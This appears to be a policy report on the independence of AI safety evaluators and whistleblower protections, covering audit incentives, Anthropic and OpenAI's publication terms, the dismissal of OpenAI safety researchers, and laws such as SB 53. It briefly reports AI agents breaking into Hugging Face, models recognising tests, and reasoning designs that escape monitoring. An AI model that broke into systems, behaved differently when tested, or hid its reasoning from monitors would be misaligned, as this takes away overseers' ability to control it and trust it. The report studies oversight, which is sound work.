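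The possibility that a model knows it is being tested mostly casts doubt on good results. Misbehavior is informative whether or not the model knew about the test. Good results need support from other evidence, such as records of how the model behaved in ordinary work or an examination of its internal workings. This is one reason evaluators ask for more than a chance to question the model.

A small team of evaluators may be unable to read everything. Six people, for example, might have time for only 50 of a company's 500 internal incident reports, chosen at random. If ten of the 500 describe serious failures, the team has about a 65% chance of reading at least one. If only one does, the chance is 10%. The team can therefore detect widespread carelessness fairly well but will probably miss a single disastrous decision. Doubling the team would raise that 10% to 20%, whereas an employee who told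 the evaluators which report to read would raise it to nearly 100%.

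## Who pays evaluators and who controls publication

Evaluators need to be willing to report serious failures and free to publish them, and commercial pressure can interfere with both. In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. This auditee-pays model gives auditors who want to be rehired a reason to be lenient. They can do this without lying, for example by running fewer tests or describing a bad result mildly.

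### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure air and water pollution on three visits a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

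Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants around two large cities. For about half of them, selected at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements.
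- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

| Share of readings | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors put airborne particles just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
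| Independent engineers found particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Auditors falsely reported a pollutant as within its limit (all pollutants) | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but the engineers found 59% of them over it. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more violations when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the result.

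The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The way the regulator set penalties probably explains this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. More accurate reports raised the chance of exposure (d) for every plant, but only the worst polluters faced a large penalty (S).

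J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, reports a 28% fall in emissions. That figure doesn't represent a typical plant, because several plants under the old arrangement had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated effect almost in half. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

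The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits might fade after two years if the engineers began colluding with the auditors. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants still pay for their audits, but the fee is now fixed and software selects the auditor.

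### Bond ratings and Arthur Andersen

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. Once S&P also charged them, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category and the difference disappeared. The average issuer saved about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

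S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had simply adopted a more generous method, ratings should have risen for other bonds too.

The comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P's earlier ratings could have been too harsh. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, mortgage securities with lower ratings defaulted more often. But this would also be true if the agencies had rated every security one grade too high.

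Charging investors for ratings creates a different conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond, for instance, would rather not see its rating fall. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias. Changing who pays may therefore only change whom the evaluator wants to please.

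An examiner can also depend on income from other work for a client. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while selling it consulting services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen's auditing business collapsed the following year.

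Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms and had a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors have more reason to guard their reputations in a market with few competitors, but that recent American experience shows this incentive isn't enough without a regulator.

In the United States, companies still pay their auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the American securities regulator wanted companies to have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

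### What AI evaluators accept from developers

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and is funded by donations, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. It does accept model access and tokens, the units in which developers bill for a model's use, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided them. It uses both for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

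Transluce is also a nonprofit. OpenAI supplies Transluce and Apollo Research with computing power, tools and access to unreleased models for their current assignments. Their reports should state whether OpenAI also pays them a fee, because readers need to know that to judge an evaluation's independence.

Goodfire, the fourth organization working with OpenAI, has a closer commercial connection. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi regards it as something like contract work. Such work may be useful for safety, but it's a weak basis for assuring the public.

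Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic follows the auditee-pays model. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed evaluators but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. It also concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

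Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage, and it could help evaluators notice problems that arise in ordinary use. But the deployment work creates a risk like Andersen's, because a consultancy that installs AI products may not want to upset a company that makes them. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the evaluation team's jobs could still depend on them.

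Access to a developer's models can influence an evaluator even when no money changes hands. An evaluator that loses access to unreleased models loses the material for its research and part of its appeal to donors and recruits. For example, according to the Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights once it has reviewed its chapter of the August risk report. Any evaluator in that position would have a reason to soften its criticism, whether or not Anthropic intends it.

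METR's record is the best evidence against the worry that companies will restrict access for evaluators who criticize them. Anthropic gave METR more access even after METR publicly criticized the company's February risk report. But Anthropic may be unusually tolerant, and evaluators that never get access produce no reports to compare. OpenAI gave METR a narrower assignment than it had proposed after METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. That could be retaliation, but a company might also keep a first assignment narrow for security reasons or to save staff time.

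### Publication terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR then publicly asked developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. The Reuters report carried by NDTV describes three tiers of access. thezvi quotes the terms Apollo announced for its work at OpenAI.

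| Term | Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic, second and third tiers (METR is in the third) | OpenAI (Apollo Research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Narrow investigations | More information in the second tier, employee-like access in the third | Agreed materials for four specific claims |
| Publication | Needs Anthropic's approval | Needs no approval | Two planned reports |
| Redactions | Anthropic can withhold approval | Anthropic can require redactions, in narrowly defined categories for METR | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
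| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Needs approval, like the rest | May challenge them publicly without revealing the missing text | May explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

The right to publish without approval is the most important difference between Anthropic's tiers. A first-tier evaluator could find a serious flaw and be unable to tell anyone outside the company. Clubic's headline about the METR agreement said that Anthropic won't be able to silence its six evaluators, but this would not be true of SecureBio.

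OpenAI's terms for Apollo are strictest on what employees say. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's records, it can report it. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declines to give it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

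One reasonable argument for checking such statements is that an engineer may be mistaken or have incomplete information. An attestation also turns a casual remark into a formal company statement that outsiders can later compare with the facts. But the same rule lets OpenAI keep an accurate remark out of the report when no written record supports it. Setting a deadline for OpenAI to correct the statement, then publishing it with the company's reply, would deal with honest mistakes without giving the company that power.

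OpenAI also limits which employees evaluators may talk to. Employees who disagree with a safety decision may be the most useful to an evaluator, but they are less likely to speak openly if the company arranges the conversation. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during outside safety work, and thezvi thinks this could make other employees more cautious. Anthropic lets its staff speak to METR's team much as they would to colleagues, which is closer to what METR asked for.

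Terms can differ between evaluators at the same company. Transluce can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Terms can also differ between projects by the same evaluator. For a joint report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR gave each company a private report and let the company approve which non-public evidence METR could use, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

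### The dispute over redactions

Developers argue that they can show evaluators more if they can keep some of it confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for evaluators as a substitute for publishing details that are commercially sensitive or could help attackers. Suppose 100 documents bear on a model's safety. An evaluator that sees 30 and can publish them all may tell the public less than one that sees all 100 and can publish 40. The second evaluator can also base its conclusions on the 60 it can't publish.

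Critics answer that the developer has a conflict of interest. The three dismissed researchers say OpenAI's arrangements make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. The information that matters most for risk is often what a company most wants to protect. Training methods, for example, are valuable to rivals but may also explain why a model deceives its users.

METR's experience with Anthropic supports both sides. METR (2025) found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic risk report justified on balance. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, against four criteria. But Anthropic later removed most of what METR had found most informative in its own November study of AI acceleration. Redactions are harder to accept when they remove the evidence for a report's argument.

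METR's right to challenge redactions publicly is a useful compromise. Readers learn from an objection that a knowledgeable outsider considers the redaction unjustified, and they can take some reassurance from METR's silence, much as buyers in Grossman's model draw conclusions from a seller's silence. That reassurance is warranted only if METR can object without risking its access and knows which category of information Anthropic is citing to justify the redaction, so that it can say whether the text fits.

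### Remedies tested and proposed

| Remedy | Where it has been in use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Certification and limits on repeat audits | Gujarat before the reform | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Random assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses together | Gujarat experiment | About 80% fewer false reports, and less pollution |
| Payment by investors instead of issuers | S&P before 1974 | Lower ratings, accuracy uncertain |
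| An oversight board for auditors | American company audits since 2002 | Adopted after Enron, while companies kept paying auditors |
| A pooled fund for AI evaluators | Nowhere yet | Proposal only |

The first row is a reason for caution about relying on accreditation. Certification can exclude incompetent evaluators, and a regulator can revoke it from dishonest ones. But Gujarat's auditors were already certified, and plants already had to change auditors every three years. AI evaluators need common standards, and METR staff contributed to one on independence, access and transparency, called AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). But a standard will have little effect if evaluators can ignore it undetected.

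Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. A separate nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a moderate audit costs $1 million or more, so $10 million would pay for at most ten.

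A fund would stop a company from rewarding a particular evaluator for a favorable report, but the companies paying into it would still share an interest in lenient evaluations. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the initial money, which would make the independence of the fund's managers especially important. Public funding would avoid this problem, but a government that wants to promote its national AI industry might not want harsh reports either.

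Neither kind of funding would guarantee access. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models at public expense, but it depends on developers' cooperation. Koivula and Tlaie propose giving evaluators a protected channel for reporting interference and penalizing companies that retaliate. Giving evaluators a legal right to finish any assessment they start would also help, because a developer could no longer end it when the early results looked bad.

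Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factories. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while only a few organizations can examine a frontier model. These organizations have different specialties, but a lottery could still choose among the two or three qualified for a given task. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI evaluator certainly would. Developers would also have to trust their secrets to an evaluator they hadn't chosen, so the organization running the lottery would need to enforce strict security rules.

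Evaluators may also go easy on a company because they hope to work there or still own its shares. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. A cooling-off period would bar evaluators from joining a developer for a year or two after examining it. Sarbanes-Oxley has a one-year rule of this kind for auditors who move into a client's top financial jobs. In AI, such a rule might discourage skilled people from becoming evaluators, since developers can pay far more. Requiring evaluators to sell their shares, or to stay off assessments of that company until they can, would deter fewer people.

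Re-checks seem easier to copy. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the same model. The team would have a 20% chance of repeating a single false result, and an 89% chance of repeating at least one if there were ten. This works well for test scores but less well for judgements such as "the risk is low", on which honest evaluators can disagree.

An "auditor of auditors" could carry out the re-checks, investigate complaints and rule on disputed redactions after reading the full text. It would itself need to be independent. In Gujarat, the engineers who did the re-checks came from colleges that never audited these plants, so they did not risk losing the plants as clients. The closest equivalent in AI might be a government laboratory with a legal right to see the models and no need for developers' contracts or free tokens.

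## Employees who report safety concerns

Evaluators work mainly from the models and records a developer gives them. Employees may also know about tests their team dropped to meet a launch date and objections that nobody wrote down. Reporters and regulators often need an insider to tell them what to ask for.

In October 2026, twenty members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about warnings from two of its employees. The letter said the employees had told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter takes this account from The New York Times. OpenAI has since replayed the incident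 through new monitors, which flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. A replay makes a monitor look better than it is, because its builders know what they are looking for. But if the account is right, two employees had identified the weakness in time for OpenAI to fix it.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, reporters and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%.

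Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can usually collect 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere, and Dyck and colleagues found no sign that rewards had produced more frivolous lawsuits. But health care also differs in other ways. For example, many people handle false bills, so more employees may have had something to report.

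The study covers only detected frauds. Fraud is also easier to prove than a careless approach to AI, because it can leave evidence such as a false invoice, while a safety researcher may have only a judgement about risk that colleagues dispute in good faith.

### Contracts and shares that keep staff quiet

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only weak duties to share what they know about their models' risks. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which may be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much, because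 it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, support open discussion, and let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization. Its most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. An employee could wrongly conclude that those channels have failed, and the information can't be made confidential again once it is published.

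The risk of losing pay can deter employees from raising safety concerns even when no contract forbids it. AI companies pay employees partly in shares that vest, which means employees come to own them in stages while they stay at the company. Anyone who loses their job normally loses their unvested shares.

Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024.

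The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. Some criticized the company openly, but outsiders couldn't tell whether those who said nothing had no complaint or had signed the agreement.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in September 2026, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger evidently felt able to say this in public while working there, which is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates dissent.

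*US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Coxon's warning drew a broader response from lawmakers than earlier statements by AI company staff had. Republican Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks, but the Senate majority leader had already described work on that legislation in July. Amodei and Altman endorsed slower development within days of the resignation, but the findings on the Hugging Face attack had come out only about two weeks earlier, so it is hard to say how much either was responding to Coxon.

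On October 5, Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Council members couldn't check this forecast the way they could check a claim that a company had skipped a test, but his testimony did help pressure the companies to answer questions. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. When the speaker asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered, "I don't know", and said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

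### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the dispute.

The researchers had been arguing inside OpenAI about chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. People can read this reasoning to see what a model is planning, and investigators had used it to study the Hugging Face attack. The three worried about new designs that would make models more capable but leave less of their reasoning readable. Balesni proposed that companies agree not to adopt designs that hide it. He says OpenAI authorized him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.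 Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack, and Greenblatt also worked on that investigation.

On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

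| Disputed point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information | A pretext for punishing people who spoke up about safety or worked with outsiders |
| Contact with outside groups | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Korbak says talking to METR was his job, and all three deny sharing confidential information outside OpenAI |
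| Signal | The company hadn't approved its use, but this wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are a normal security practice |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself wasn't the problem | She had asked OpenAI to remove it, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported this |

OpenAI told NPR that each of the three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement in which the company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Their open letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, says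 they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

OpenAI hasn't published the evidence for its account, so outsiders don't know what information it believes the three mishandled or who received it. Nobody has publicly shown that any of them was The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies leaking. The researchers haven't shown that they lost their jobs because of their views on safety. The timing looks suspicious, but anyone investigating a leak would naturally start with the staff who talked most to outsiders. It would help to know how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rules but had never raised a safety concern.

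Earlier cases are inconclusive. OpenAI dismissed two other researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that her dismissal was retaliation.

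The House members' letter asked OpenAI to say by November 13 what the three researchers had shared and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon outside evaluation. OpenAI has not abandoned it, and in November it reached agreements, though limited ones, with four evaluators.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. Its whistleblower rules cover reports of some risks even when no other law is broken, as the 2024 letter had asked. The table compares these rules with the European Union's and with those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress.

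| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Proposed US federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Which reports | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a poor response to a specific danger |
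| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The employer or an authority, and the public in some circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |
| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees for a successful claimant | Compensation and interim relief, with the burden of proof on the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

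SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

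SB 53's definition of an employee leaves out many people who might notice a danger. The contractors who used Anthropic's models without weapons filters were well placed to see dangerous answers, but the law doesn't protect contractors. An Anthropic or OpenAI engineer with no safety duties would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

SB 53 would also only partly protect the three OpenAI researchers. It could cover what they told managers about a specific danger, though a court might find a general worry about unreadable models too vague. It does not protect conversations with METR, Redwood or a reporter.

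The EU's whistleblower rules let someone go public if an authority doesn't act in time or the danger is imminent. The rules still cover only reports about breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach. People who report breaches of the AI Act gained protection from retaliation in August 2026. A researcher in San Francisco probably couldn't use these rules to challenge a dismissal there.

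The federal act would fill several of SB 53's gaps, but Congress hasn't passed it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In late September 2026, he tried to pass it quickly in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the act was still pending on November 5 and wouldn't pay rewards to whistleblowers.

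A New York City bill would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay. The fraud study suggests that this could work, but AI fines may be too small. If an engineer has $2 million in unvested shares and sees a 30% chance that reporting a violation will cost her the job, her expected loss is $600,000. If she would receive a fifth of a $1 million fine and the case has an even chance of success, her expected reward is only $100,000. The fine would have to be $6 million for the expected reward to match her expected loss. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases that bring in more than $1 million, so an employee who knows that a company misled investors about safety may already have a stronger financial reason to report it.

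### Protecting secrets without silencing staff

AI companies have good reasons to guard some information from thieves and rivals, and a leak that reveals a safety problem can make the problem worse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report about Astra "confused", but he also worried that the report could start a race to build models nobody can monitor. The public also learned of a possible loss of oversight from that report.

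Strict enforcement can also deter people who would never leak anything from raising safety concerns. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both have an interest in the dispute, and nobody has measured the effect, but it could be large. If five employees know about a disabled safeguard and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 83%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls to 41%. The actual chance would probably be lower still, because frightened people tend to stay silent when their colleagues do.

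Employees' safety reports would best go to people who can understand and act on them but have no commercial use for the secrets they contain. A government office with technical staff would fit this description better than a newspaper or a rival's employee. Federal trade-secret law already protects people who confidentially give secrets to officials to report a suspected violation of law. Legislators could extend that protection to contractors and to reports of serious dangers that aren't yet illegal. It would also need to cover employees who report in good faith but turn out to be wrong, though not anyone who gives a model's files to a competitor.

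Staff who work with outside evaluators also need to know in advance what they may say. Anthropic has told its employees which categories of information to keep from METR. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak wants companies to write specific rules for contact with auditors. Such rules could require a messaging system that keeps a record and lets company security staff read it only with an independent reviewer's permission. If messages disappear, neither the employee nor the company can prove whether the employee revealed anything confidential.

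The same reviewer could examine the evidence before a company dismisses anyone who has recently reported a danger. This would delay some justified dismissals, but the company could suspend the person's access to sensitive systems in the meantime. After seeing both sides' evidence, the reviewer could also tell the remaining staff whether the dismissal was justified, without revealing the secret involved.

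Whoever receives an employee's report needs the power to act on it. Under SB 53, an employee can tell California's attorney general about a catastrophic risk that doesn't involve a broken rule, but the law gives the attorney general no power to stop a model's release because of such a risk.

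## Disclosure and audit laws and their enforcement

A developer that admits a safety failure may lose customers to a rival that does not disclose its own. A disclosure law reduces that disadvantage by requiring the same facts from every large developer. It can also penalize false statements and give an authority the power to demand documents.

A law with a large enough penalty can also change the race between developers. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, carelessness earned a developer an extra $10 million if its rival was careful and an extra $20 million if its rival was careless. An expected penalty of just over $20 million for carelessness would make care the better choice whatever the rival did, so neither company would have to trust the other. The American laws passed so far fall well short of this, with smaller fines that mostly punish a company for failing to disclose something or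 for breaking its own rules.

### The laws compared

California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and the amendment that finalized it, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word. Illinois then passed SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modeled in significant part on the other two. The European Union's AI Act covers many of the same companies, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply.

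| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Largely the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties normally above 10²⁵ operations |
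| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | A summary of training data and, under the Code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| What they report, and how fast | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Serious incidents without undue delay, which the Code puts at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
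| Outside assessment | Not required | Not required | Yearly independent audit | The Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

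These laws fix some of the problems with voluntary reports. SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety report no later than a model's release if the model used enough computing power to be covered. Releasing a covered model's report as late as Google released the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must also publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

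SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. A company must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An attorney general who later doubts a redaction can try to obtain that text.

### What developers still decide for themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework and follow it, but lets the company choose its own danger thresholds, tests and safeguards. A developer with a demanding framework therefore runs a greater risk of a fine than one with a vague framework, which gives developers' lawyers a reason to recommend softer promises. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though it gave other reasons and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision.

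The first public dispute under SB 53 was about a company's own framework. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He argued that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. California's attorney general told Fortune only that his department was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

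SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also leaves a lot out. Three of the four kinds it lists require someone to have suffered harm, such as an injury caused by a model that escaped its developer's control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

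Under this definition, OpenAI's agents may not have caused a reportable incident when they broke into Hugging Face, because nobody is known to have been injured and no reported loss came near $1 billion. Anthropic's missing weapons filters wouldn't have counted as an incident either, although California could act if the gap violated the company's own framework or made one of its statements false. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that legislators deliberately narrowed some categories to incidents that result in actual harm. Disclosure in mining suggests that this was a mistake, because citations and danger orders reveal carelessness before anyone gets hurt.

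The event that triggers a reporting period matters more than the period's length. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't investigate may never have to report. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. That may be too little time to establish what happened, but both laws let the developer amend its first report.

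The public won't see these reports because California and New York exempt them from public-records law, along with the summaries that large developers submit about the risks of models they use internally. California will publish anonymized totals from January 2027, and New York will do so a year later. Officials who receive the full reports may be able to act on them, but customers and investors won't be able to use the totals to compare developers.

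### Adding audits

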